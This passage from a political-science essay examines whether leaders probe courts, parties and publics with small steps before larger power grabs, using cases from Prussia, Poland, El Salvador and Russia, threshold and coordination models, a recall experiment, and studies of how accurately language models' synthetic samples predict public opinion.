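Documents or testimony may also show that he or his staff studied the reaction. Most governments want to know how people respond to their actions, so an opinion poll about a court reform is weak evidence of a probe unless something indicates that a larger decision depended on it. An official note written before the next step is better evidence than a memoir written after it succeeded, for the same reason that Rákosi's boasts need caution.

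Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a step is a test at 20 per cent. If deniable steps are twice as common among tests as among other steps, learning that this one was deniable raises the chance only to about 33 per cent. A meeting minute that is ten times as likely to exist if the step was a test would instead raise it to about 71 per cent. These ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

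A leader can also learn from a step that he took for some other reason. The records of his intentions may then show no sign of a test, even though his later conduct shows that he learned from the step. Whether he meant it as a test may not matter much to a court deciding how firmly to respond, but it matters a great deal to a historian who wants to know how often leaders deliberately test their opponents.

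### Prussia, July 1932

About three-fifths of Germans lived in Prussia, and its government, led by Social Democrats, controlled a large police force. The governing parties had lost their majority in the state election of April 1932 and remained in office as caretakers. On 20 July the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, told the Prussian ministers that President Paul von Hindenburg had appointed him Reich commissioner for Prussia. Papen dismissed the premier, Otto Braun, and the interior minister, Carl Severing. The army took charge of public order in Berlin and the surrounding province of Brandenburg.

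Papen said the Prussian government was failing to keep order against the Communists, and described the takeover as temporary. Three days before the takeover, 18 people had died in Altona, near Hamburg, in violence that began with a Nazi march. But Hindenburg had signed the decree on 14 July, before those deaths, and left the date blank.

Severing declared that he would yield only to force, and left his office that evening when the new police chief came with officers to remove him. Soldiers arrested the commanders of the Berlin police. Trade union leaders had helped to defeat a military coup in 1920 by calling a general strike, but with more than five million people unemployed they did not call another. Together with the Social Democrats, they urged their members to respond by voting in the Reichstag election on 31 July. Prussia appealed to Germany's constitutional court, which refused on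 25 July to suspend the takeover. In October the court ruled that Papen could run the administration temporarily but could not remove the ministers from office altogether, and Papen kept control of the police and the ministries.

Papen's move against the Prussian government was decisive and hardly a probe, since he acted openly, with troops, and won control of the Prussian police at once. Fearon's account of shifting power fits it better. In his model, a side with almost no chance in a fight may prefer to give up quietly, and the Prussian ministers seem to have seen their position this way.

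An earlier decree is a better candidate for a probe. On 28 June the Reich government overrode state bans on political uniforms, so the southern states had to let uniformed Nazis march. Bavaria and Baden protested but did not resist by force. The decree did Papen little harm, and it showed how willing the states were to defy him. The claim that it influenced the decision to take over Prussia is an inference from the order of events.

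It is also unclear how much anyone learned from the events of July. Joseph Goebbels, who was not in the government, wrote in his diary that the Left had missed its great chance. He published an edited version of the diary in 1934, when he had good reason to make the Nazi victory look inevitable.

Government records suggest more doubt. In late November the army held a war game to find out whether it could cope with a general strike and simultaneous Nazi and Communist uprisings. Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott told the cabinet on 2 December that it could not. Papen, who wanted to go on governing without the Reichstag, lost the chancellorship to Kurt von Schleicher. Schleicher was the defence minister and his officers had run the war game, so its result may not have been impartial. The minutes of Hitler's first cabinet meeting, on 30 January 1933, record his concern that banning the Communist Party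 might cause a general strike, even though the unions had done nothing six months earlier.

### Poland, July 2017

The Law and Justice party won Poland's presidency and then a parliamentary majority in 2015. In July 2017 it hurried three bills on the courts through parliament. One let the justice minister replace the heads of the ordinary courts. Another ended the terms of the judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates new judges, and let parliament choose their successors. The third would have retired every Supreme Court judge except those the justice minister chose to keep. The government argued that judges had become a self-selecting caste, some of them left over from communist rule, and that elected politicians should have more say in appointing them.

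Crowds protested in Warsaw and dozens of other towns. On 19 July the European Commission warned it was close to starting a procedure that could suspend Poland's voting rights in the European Union. On 24 July President Andrzej Duda, who had come from the governing party, announced he would veto the bills on the Supreme Court and the National Council, but he signed the bill on the ordinary courts. That evening the prime minister, Beata Szydło, said the government would not give up its reform.

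Duda proposed his own versions in September, and parliament passed them in December. The new Supreme Court law required judges to retire at 65 instead of 70 unless the president let them stay. When it took effect in July 2018, the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, came to work anyway. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland in October to let the affected judges return. Parliament reversed the early retirements the following month but kept the new method of choosing the National Council.

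The bills were public and bore the party's name, so nobody could have passed them off as an accident. They could be reversed, like any legislation, but the party tried hard to keep them. The next step did depend on the reaction, because the December law was narrower than the July bill and replaced a general purge with a retirement age. A party might make such changes after discovering how much the president and the public would accept. But Duda may also have objected mainly to the justice minister's new powers, since his own version gave him the most important ones. If so, the change came from a bargain between allies, and the party may have learned nothing about its opponents. Nothing in Szydło's response on the evening of the veto suggests that the party had planned the bills as a test.

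Grillo and Prato apply their theory to Poland mainly through a different episode, a proposed near-total ban on abortion. In September 2016 the party let the ban advance in parliament, although only 11 per cent of the public wanted tighter rules. More than 100,000 people protested on 3 October, and parliament rejected the bill three days later. The party's support fell from about 40 per cent in the summer to 35 per cent, then recovered to 38 per cent, so the party did not end up with the gain that the theory allows for. The court bills fit the theory less well, because the president stopped them against the government's wishes and the party introduced new versions within months.

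In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues classify Poland as a case of "legislative capture", in which a disciplined majority uses its control of parliament to weaken other institutions. They note that early changes of this kind can look innocuous, which slows the opposition down. A party with such a majority has less need to test the legislature, and it can benefit from confusion about its aims even if it learns nothing about the opposition.

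### El Salvador, 2020 to 2025

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019 without a majority in the Legislative Assembly. The restrainers' responses changed considerably over the next six years.

| Date | Step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2020 | Bukele enters the Assembly with armed soldiers to press deputies to approve a $109 million security loan | Most deputies stay away and do not approve the loan; the next day the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber forbids him to use the army in this way |
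| April 2020 | He says he will not obey the Chamber's order to stop detaining people for breaking the pandemic lockdown | The Chamber repeats its order; the police continue the detentions |
| 1 May 2021 | A new Assembly, with 64 votes out of 84, removes all five judges of the Chamber, and also the attorney general | The judges declare their removal unconstitutional; police escort their replacements into the building; the United States redirects some aid away from state bodies |
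| 3 September 2021 | The new judges rule that a president may seek immediate re-election | The electoral tribunal accepts the ruling; thousands march in the capital on 15 September |
| 31 July 2025 | The Assembly votes 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election and extend the presidential term to six years | The opposition's three deputies vote against; the US State Department defends the Assembly's right to decide |

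The events of February 2020 fit the description of a probe better than anything in Prussia or Poland. Bukele left the building the same day and suffered no lasting penalty. Nobody could have been certain beforehand that soldiers would enter the chamber on his orders, but by that evening he knew they would. He also knew many deputies would not be frightened into voting for the loan, and polls later showed that most Salvadorans still approved of him.

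Bukele's government maintained that the constitution allowed ministers to summon the Assembly, and that deputies were holding up money needed to fight the gangs. He told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that a dictator would have taken control of everything that night. No published document or testimony shows that he went there to see how people would react. He may simply have wanted the loan and expected the soldiers to get it for him, so the claim that he was testing anyone is an inference from what the day revealed.

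His defiance of the Constitutional Chamber two months later is slightly better evidence of learning. The confrontation in February had given him no new legal powers, yet he rejected an order from the country's highest constitutional judges, as one would expect if he had concluded that the court could not enforce its rulings. But the pandemic had begun by then, and many people were frightened enough to support harsh measures, so he might have defied the judges in April even if he had never entered the Assembly.

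The removal of the judges is easier to explain. Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in February 2021, and with its allies it had the two-thirds majority that the constitution requires to remove Supreme Court judges. They used that majority on the new Assembly's first day. The deputies said the judges had endangered public health by obstructing the government's pandemic response, and Bukele told foreign critics that he was cleaning house and that it was none of their business. His opponents may have been no more willing to give way than in 2020, but they no longer had the votes to stop him. Luo and Przeworski's account of accumulated advantage fits this better than an account based on learning, although the advantage came from winning an election.

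After that, each step made the next one easier, much as in Cheung's comparison with chess. The replacement judges let Bukele stand again, and he won a second term in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. In January 2025 the Assembly finished changing the rules for constitutional amendments. An amendment had previously needed the approval of a second Assembly, chosen at a later election, but now a single Assembly could approve and ratify one with a three-quarters majority. Six months later the deputies used the new procedure to abolish the limit on re-election.

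Bukele defended the vote by saying that most developed countries let their head of government be re-elected without limit. That is broadly true of parliamentary systems, but their legislatures can usually remove a prime minister at any time. By 2025, foreign governments were among the few potential checks on him whose reaction was still uncertain. The American response was much milder than in 2021, and Bukele may have expected this because of his good relations with the Trump administration. He already had the votes, and we can again only infer whether that expectation affected the timing.

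## When the reaction to a small step misleads about a large one

When Bukele entered the Legislative Assembly in February 2020, he learned that soldiers would follow him there, but not whether they would have arrested the deputies on his orders. Every probe leaves this kind of uncertainty, because the power-seeker sees the reaction to one act and has to guess the reaction to another. The worked example above avoided this difficulty by treating an opposition as either strong or weak. Real restrainers watch each other, hide their opinions, disagree about what counts as a violation, and sometimes react with the next test in mind.

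### A crowd that differs by one person

Sunstein's idea that people have different thresholds for joining a protest goes back to Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which adapted it from Schelling's work on residential segregation. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the point at which enough others have joined for the risk to seem worthwhile.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person riots. The change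 raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" among solid citizens in the second.

His arithmetic also shows how a quiet reaction to a small step can mislead. Suppose the second crowd gathers after a minor breach of the constitution, and one person protests. The leader then does something slightly worse, which lowers everyone's threshold in the same crowd by one (except the first protester's, which is already 0). Two people are now willing to join the first protester, those three are enough to bring in others, and soon all 100 are protesting.

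The same thing can happen in a less artificial crowd. If a share *r* of the crowd is rioting now, everyone whose threshold is at or below *r* will riot in the next period. The riot stops growing when that group's share of the crowd, *F*(*r*), equals *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about six people when the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is just below 12.2, but spreads to nearly everyone when it is just above. He could explain this jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

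A small group can also mislead by chance. Suppose that thresholds in a city are spread evenly, as in the first crowd, and that groups of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of the groups contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half of the groups therefore produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a group whose thresholds exactly matched the city's spread. A power-seeker who provoked one such group and saw nothing happen would have learned very little about the city.

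Some crowds that look quiet really are unlikely to riot. When Granovetter's colleagues ran simulations in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the crowd with the gap at threshold 1 rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. The crowd without the gap was fragile and usually ended with a single rioter. Granovetter chose these thresholds for illustration rather than measuring real people's. The model is probably most relevant to protests, strikes and mutinies, where acting alone is dangerous, and less relevant to a judge, who can issue a ruling whatever her colleagues in other courts do.

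### Opposition that people keep to themselves

An observer could in principle foresee these jumps if he knew everyone's threshold, but he usually can't learn everyone's threshold, partly because of preference falsification. In Kuran's (1989) model in *Sparks and prairie fires*, each person weighs two things when choosing which side to support in public: the rewards and penalties for taking that side, which depend on how many others support it, and the discomfort of saying something she does not believe. She ignores her own effect on the outcome because it is so small.

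In a simple version, a person's private preference for the opposition is a number between 0 and 1, and the two considerations matter equally. She opposes the government openly if this number plus the share of people she expects to oppose it openly exceeds 1. Suppose 10 per cent of the population are at 0.95, 70 per cent at 0.8 and 20 per cent at 0.3. Four-fifths of the country prefer the opposition. But if everyone expects 10 per cent to oppose the government openly, exactly 10 per cent do, and the government looks secure.

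Then something happens that leads people to expect open opposition of 21 per cent. The 70 per cent now speak out too, bringing the total to 80 per cent. The remaining fifth, who liked the government, now find it safer to pretend they didn't. A leader who had taken a small step beforehand would have seen opposition from a tenth of the population, and might have concluded that nobody else was opposed.

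A small step can itself change what people expect others to do. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) models a revolutionary vanguard whose violence everyone sees before deciding whether to mobilise. In the model, the violence influences that decision only through the information it conveys. A public protest against a small abuse could work the same way, by showing people that others share their anger.

As historical evidence, Kuran cites well-informed people who failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure; he fled 16 months later. Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that he doubted the Shah could be toppled. As late as that December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that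 men of his age would not live to see the revolution in Russia.

In Eastern Europe, the revolutions surprised even the people who made them. When the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected such a revolution a year before, about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. Communist governments commissioned opinion research but kept the findings from citizens. *Now out of Never* records that every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on this research carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends and acquaintances.

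East Germany also shows how a quiet response to an abuse can mislead. The government falsified the results of local elections on 7 May 1989. Activists who had watched the count documented the fraud, but only small groups protested, and the police dispersed them. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Hidden opposition explains only part of the difference. Hungary had also opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and it was increasingly clear that Soviet troops would not intervene.

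The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp questions how invincible the regime looked to the protesters. He argues from surveys conducted in 1990 that they overestimated their chance of changing it. But they answered after they had won, and people who know how events turned out tend to remember being more confident than they were. Opp's finding also concerns people who protested, and Kuran's theory is consistent with some of them having been bolder than the rest.

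In an interview published by Persuasion, Kuran says preference falsification also explains the surprise of Brexit and of Donald Trump's first election. These are weaker cases, because polls before the Brexit referendum were close, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research's review of the 2016 polls found little evidence that Trump's voters had hidden their choice. A surprising election result may just mean that observers were too confident in a narrow lead. Whether a language model could recover opinions that people do hide is a separate question.

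### Violations that everyone recognises

Restrainers who state their opinions openly can still fail to act because they disagree about whether a leader has crossed a line. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A leader can survive opposition from some groups, but not from enough of them acting together, so no group wants to resist alone. Because the groups have different interests and ideas about the limits on his power, they may find it hard to agree on when to act.

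Suppose a president faces a court, a newspaper, a trade union and the deputies of his own party, and they can stop him only if all four act. Each would gain 3 if a violation were stopped but loses 1 by resisting, even if the resistance fails. Any of the four that sees a violation will resist only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other three will too.

Suppose also that each has a 60 per cent chance of regarding a small, ambiguous step as a violation, independently of the others. Even if everyone who saw a violation meant to resist, the chance that the other three would all do so is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. So nobody resists, although each was more likely than not to think the step was wrong. If the step is flagrant, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising it as a violation, that chance rises to about 73 per cent. Resistance now makes sense, and all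 four resist about 66 per cent of the time.

Resistance becomes worthwhile quite suddenly, when the chance that each restrainer recognises the violation passes about 69 per cent. A president who tried only the small step would see no resistance and might expect a larger step to meet only a little. Even above that threshold, the restrainers may all stay passive if each expects the others to. Papen's takeover of Prussia was a flagrant violation, and the unions still did not call a strike.

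Weingast applies his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, the Crown had driven its Whig opponents out of many town governments with Tory support. When James II turned against the Tories too, leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. James could infer very little from the Tories' earlier support about what they would do when he threatened their own positions. Other things also united the parties against him, especially the birth in June 1688 of a son who would be raised a Catholic. William also brought a large army.

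Law can help people who might restrain a government agree on when to act. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can punish violations collectively without a central enforcer, but only if they share a way of deciding what to punish. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to administrators whom a government asks to violate human rights. If officials all know the law, and know that their colleagues know it too, each has more reason to expect the others to refuse an illegal order. An official's response to an order of doubtful legality may therefore be a poor guide to her response to a plainly illegal one.

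### Opponents who expect another test

Restrainers may also choose their reaction partly for what it will teach the power-seeker. Two economics papers from 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explain why a weak defender might fight. In both papers' models, an established firm faces a series of possible competitors and would lose more from a price war than from sharing the market. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the firm likes to fight, it may start a price war with an early entrant to scare off the rest.

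In Kreps and Wilson's model, suppose a challenger gains half a unit if the defender gives way, loses half a unit if she fights, and initially sees a 1 per cent chance that she is strong. If at least seven opportunities to challenge her remain, nobody does, because even a weak defender would fight to protect her reputation. When six remain, a challenge becomes worthwhile. She fights 32 per cent of the time, but nearly all of those fights are bluffs by a weak defender, so a fight raises the estimated chance that she is strong from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent.

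Weak oppositions often resist here, so resistance is much weaker evidence of strength than in the earlier worked example, where they seldom did. The next challenger may still stay away, because a weak defender might bluff again. Bluffing becomes less worthwhile as fewer challenges remain, and a weak defender always gives way at the last one. Early resistance can therefore make an opposition look stronger than it will be when the decisive move comes.

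Each challenger in the model acts only once. A president who mounts challenges repeatedly can gain more from exposing a bluff, so those trying to restrain him may find it harder to bluff him than a series of one-time challengers. There is also little direct evidence that judges or legislators reason like firms in a price war.

A strong opponent may let a small step pass. An officer who intends to refuse any order to fire on demonstrators has good reason to obey an order to move barricades, because if he refused, he might lose his command before the order to fire came. A court that relies on public support to enforce its rulings may also put off a confrontation until it has a case that the public understands.

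Such behaviour can change what silence means. Suppose strong oppositions in the earlier example let the probe pass 90 per cent of the time instead of 30, as often as weak ones do. Silence would then leave the estimated chance that the opposition is weak at 60 per cent, and the president would have learned nothing. If weak oppositions also bluffed often enough to let the probe pass only 60 per cent of the time, silence would lower the estimate to 50 per cent, and a quiet reaction would be a reason for caution rather than encouragement.

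### An experiment on the order of violations

Most of this is theory, supported by cases that scholars chose because the outcome was surprising. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) ran an experiment on how voters respond to a series of violations. In January 2024, he asked 4,234 American adults to imagine a governor of their state who shared their policy views and, unless they were independents, their party. They read about six of the governor's actions, one at a time and described as three months apart. After each one, they said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

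Three groups read about the same six violations of democratic principles in different orders. The 1,568 people in an earlier survey had rated barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities as the mildest, and proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission as the gravest. A fourth group read about acts that were controversial but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill. Yeung registered his design and main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method later just because it gives a striking result.

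| Order of the governor's acts | Respondents | Likelihood of turning to recall in any period, compared with the fourth group |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest violation to gravest | 1,061 | 37% higher |
| Gravest violation to mildest | 1,046 | 81% higher |
| No regular order | 1,067 | 43% higher |
| Controversial acts only | 1,060 | (baseline) |

Respondents took longer to turn against a governor whose violations grew worse than one whose violations became milder. In any given period, those who saw the violations become milder were 32 per cent more likely to vote for recall for the first time than those who saw them grow worse (95 per cent confidence interval, 20 to 45 per cent). After the first act, 30 per cent voted to remove the governor who had begun with the mildest violation, against 52 per cent for the one who had begun with the gravest. The results therefore gave little support to the theory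 that a leader can win voters back by following a serious violation with milder ones, perhaps because many had already turned against him.

Yeung had predicted that rising severity would also protect the governor better than an irregular order, but he found no statistically significant difference. This makes it harder to argue that careful escalation itself keeps voters quiet, since a governor may only need to avoid starting with his worst act.

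The order also mattered less over time. By the sixth act, 81 to 82 per cent of respondents in each of the three violation groups had voted for recall at least once. A governor who measured the reaction to his mildest violation would have found 30 per cent against him, although more than 80 per cent would vote to remove him at some point in the next fifteen months. But 60 per cent of the fourth group also voted for recall at least once, so much of the increase would probably have happened without any violations. Respondents could also change their minds after voting for recall, so these totals do not show how many opposed the governor at the end.

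The experiment provides little evidence about decisive moves because Yeung deliberately left out extreme acts such as political violence or abolishing term limits. Respondents in the earlier survey rated the mildest violation at 50 and the gravest at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the governor's actions affected the recall procedure, whereas real leaders often weaken the institutions that could remove them.

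Respondents to the survey also had no long-standing loyalty to the imaginary governor, and he gave no speeches defending what he had done. They answered privately, did not see how others answered, and risked nothing by opposing him, so it could not produce the cascades that Granovetter and Kuran describe. The experiment cannot show what a judge or an officer would do. Its clearest lesson is about ordinary voters, who may let a first violation pass and react to a later one. Of the respondents who did not vote for recall after the gravest violation, a third voted for it after the next one.

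### Russia and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022

Russia's two attacks on Ukraine are often seen as a case where a government learned the wrong lesson from a limited step. On 27 February 2014, days after President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. The Ukrainian garrisons put up almost no armed resistance, and Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. Vladimir Putin first called the soldiers local self-defence forces, then admitted in April that Russian troops had been involved.

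Western governments imposed travel bans on selected individuals and froze their assets. The European Union did not restrict Russian banks and oil technology until the end of July, after a missile had brought down a Malaysian airliner over territory held by Russian-backed forces. The United States did not approve the sale of anti-tank missiles to Ukraine until 2017. By then, European companies had agreed to help build Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

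The response to the full invasion of 24 February 2022 was much stronger. Ukrainian forces stopped the advance on Kyiv, and Russia withdrew from northern Ukraine within about six weeks. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut several banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network, and sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons. In the UN General Assembly, 141 countries condemned the invasion, compared with the 100 that voted in 2014 to reject the change in Crimea's status.

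Russia seized Crimea to keep it, so the seizure was more than a probe, but Putin could still have drawn a lesson from how easily it succeeded. The plan for 2022 suggests that he expected another easy victory. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that Russia intended to invade over ten days and be ready to annex the country by August. Riot police travelled with some of the columns heading for Kyiv, which would make sense if Moscow expected to control crowds soon after the troops arrived.

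But this expectation may not have come from Crimea, which was a very unusual place to test Ukrainian resistance. Most of its people were ethnic Russians, Russia already had a naval base there, and the government in Kyiv was only days old. Evidence from elsewhere in Ukraine suggested that Russia would meet more resistance. In an April 2014 survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, only about 15 per cent of people in eight southern and eastern regions wanted their region to join Russia, and about 70 per cent did not. Pro-Russian groups tried to take over Kharkiv and Odesa that spring and failed. By 2022, Ukraine's army had also been fighting in the east for eight years.

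Bad advice is another explanation. *Russia's spies misread Ukraine and misled Kremlin as war loomed* (Miller and Belton, *Washington Post*, 2022) reported that polls prepared for Russia's security service showed many Ukrainians were ready to resist. According to officials interviewed for the article, the service still told the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops. Putin may not have wanted to hear otherwise, since he had published an essay in July 2021 claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. If these accounts are right, the Kremlin had better evidence than the reaction to its seizure of Crimea and ignored it.

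Governments that did not share Moscow's illusions about Ukrainian identity also underestimated Ukraine's army. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The Americans may also have inferred too much from the collapse in Crimea, but their mistake makes it harder to blame Moscow's on a lesson that only Russian planners drew.

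The claim is more convincing about Western governments, because they tried to correct the lesson of 2014 and apparently failed. After President Joe Biden spoke to Putin in December 2021, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that "things we did not do in 2014, we are prepared to do now". As in Fearon's model, Putin could easily discount a threat that anyone could make, and 2014 gave him a reason to do so. In January, Biden said that allies might argue about how to respond to a "minor incursion". Weingast's account would lead one to expect such disagreement over an ambiguous violation.

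Russia had prepared for sanctions by building up its reserves to more than $600 billion and holding less of them in dollars. But it left nearly half where Western governments could freeze them, and after they did, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in March 2022 that nobody had foreseen it. Lavrov wanted to portray the freeze as theft, so he may have exaggerated his surprise. Putin may also have expected severe sanctions and thought Ukraine was worth enduring them. He also had precedents besides Crimea. Western governments had reacted mildly to Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, and the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 may have led him to think that the United States was tired of foreign commitments.

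The Crimean precedent therefore probably contributed more to Russia's misjudgement of Western governments than to its misjudgement of Ukraine, though no published Kremlin document shows how much it mattered. The two mistakes were also connected, because Western support grew once Ukraine had shown that it would fight. Germany had offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets in January and was still refusing to send weapons when the invasion began. It changed its policy two days later. Even a Russian planner who knew the German chancellor's exact intentions on 23 February might have predicted a weaker response than the one that followed.

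## How well AI models predict public reactions

The Kremlin ignored polls of real people before it invaded Ukraine. A power-seeker who relied on silicon sampling would have only a language model's estimate of what such polls would find, and that estimate is more reliable for some questions than for others.

Average opinion, such as the share of voters who approve of the president, is the easiest thing to estimate. Estimating how widely opinions vary and how they differ between groups is harder, and predicting how opinion will change after a future event is harder still. The hardest thing to predict is what people will do when they could lose their jobs or liberty for it, as they might for joining a protest. A president thinking of postponing an election would mainly need to know how opinion would change and what people would do, but most of the evidence is about estimating existing opinion.

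### Building a silicon sample

A silicon sample starts from descriptions of people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used descriptions of 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each prompt told GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's models, that the year was 2020 and that a researcher had come to visit. It then listed 14 facts about one respondent, including age, occupation, religion, ethnicity and parents' education, followed by the survey's questions and the permitted answers. The model answered each question with a number.

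A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers ran it 30 times for every respondent, producing 60,360 synthetic interviews. Asking the questions a few at a time took about 335 hours of computing and cost $604. Asking them all in a single prompt took about 50 hours and cost $302, and the answers were about as accurate. Interviewers for the original survey mostly visited people at home.

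The researcher may then weight the answers so that the mix of described people matches the population. Suppose 70 per cent of the descriptions are of graduates, compared with 40 per cent of the population. If 60 per cent of the synthetic graduates and 40 per cent of the others support the president, the raw result is 54 per cent and the weighted result is 48 per cent. Weighting cannot correct the answers themselves, so if real graduates dislike the president, the weighted figure will still be wrong.

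The last step is to compare the result with a survey of real people on the same question. A president can produce a silicon sample in a few days to predict how the public would react to something no president has done, but he has nothing to check it against.

### The first results

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that the synthetic respondents had an average 39.1 per cent chance of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4 per cent for the real ones. But OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, after years of published writing about that election, and reproducing a known pattern is easier than predicting a new one.

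James Bisbee and colleagues were more sceptical a year later. Every average in their synthetic sample fell within one standard deviation of the real average, but that is a loose test. If people rate a politician from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, a synthetic average of 45 passes even when the real one is 70. The synthetic answers also varied too little, and would often have led researchers to wrong conclusions about which groups liked which politicians. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results when run again within three months.

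*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict how seeing particular material changes people's survey answers. It used 70 survey experiments in which researchers had shown different material to randomly chosen groups of Americans and compared their answers. The difference between the groups is the *treatment effect*, an estimate of how much the material changed people's responses. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as members of each group and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.85, which equalled or beat that of human forecasters.

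Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to improve the descriptions by interviewing about 1,000 people for two hours each and building an agent from each interview. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents scored 85 per cent on questions from a major American survey, measured against how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers when asked again, that score means the agents matched 68 per cent of their answers. Interviews on this scale are expensive, and people who distrust their government may not speak freely to a stranger for two hours.

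### Average opinion

Later work has weakened the claim that a model can stand in for a poll. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a large test, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded "Not Really". Pew created a "digital twin" of each of several thousand people on its survey panel to compare the twins' answers with those of the real people. It did this for three surveys from January, March and April 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026).

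Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that synthetic survey results from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, differed from real ones by 12 percentage points on average. An error of that size can turn a majority of 55 per cent into a minority of 43. In a random sample of 1,000 real people, chance usually causes an error of no more than three points, although polls have other errors too.

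Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Opus with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the January survey. Their average errors were similar, at 11.4 and 13.3 points, but they went wrong on different questions. In the real survey, 69 per cent of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going. Opus put the figure at 70 per cent and GPT-5.1 at 100. In the same survey, 56 per cent said most big issues have clear solutions, which GPT-5.1 put at 57 per cent and Opus at 25. Someone who had only the synthetic results could not have known which model was closer on either question. Pew ran both models at a low reasoning setting and accepts that newer ones may do better.

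Models have also misjudged how popular politicians are. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) studied predictions that nine model configurations made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine overestimated the share of people with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The median estimate was about 60 per cent, 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, and two versions of GPT-4 went above 80 per cent. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll.

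Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from a decade of coverage of Trump as a politician but much less coverage of Harris as a candidate. With internet access, the models' answers changed more often but were not consistently more accurate. The comparison is not exact, because the models were asked to forecast exit polls, whereas the real polls were of adults or voters before election day, but that difference could hardly explain a gap of 30 points.

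### Variation and subgroups

The people most likely to resist first seldom hold average opinions, so even a perfect estimate of average opinion would be a poor guide to theirs. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's average answers for Singapore were moderately close to the real ones, typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations, but its answers had less than a quarter of the real spread. Asked whether political violence can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), every synthetic respondent answered 1. Real Singaporeans averaged 1.53, so at least some of them thought it sometimes could be.

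Suppose people's willingness to protest, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, and everyone above 80 protests. In a city of a million people, about 6,200 would protest. An AI model that got the average right but kept only 24 per cent of the spread would predict that nobody would. If people join once enough others have, as in Granovetter's model, those 6,200 could decide whether the rest of the city joins in.

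The model lost much less variation on homosexuality, which is openly disputed in Singapore, and kept about two-thirds of the real spread. It may therefore do better on disagreements that people have written a lot about, which would not include a president's first open defiance of the constitution.

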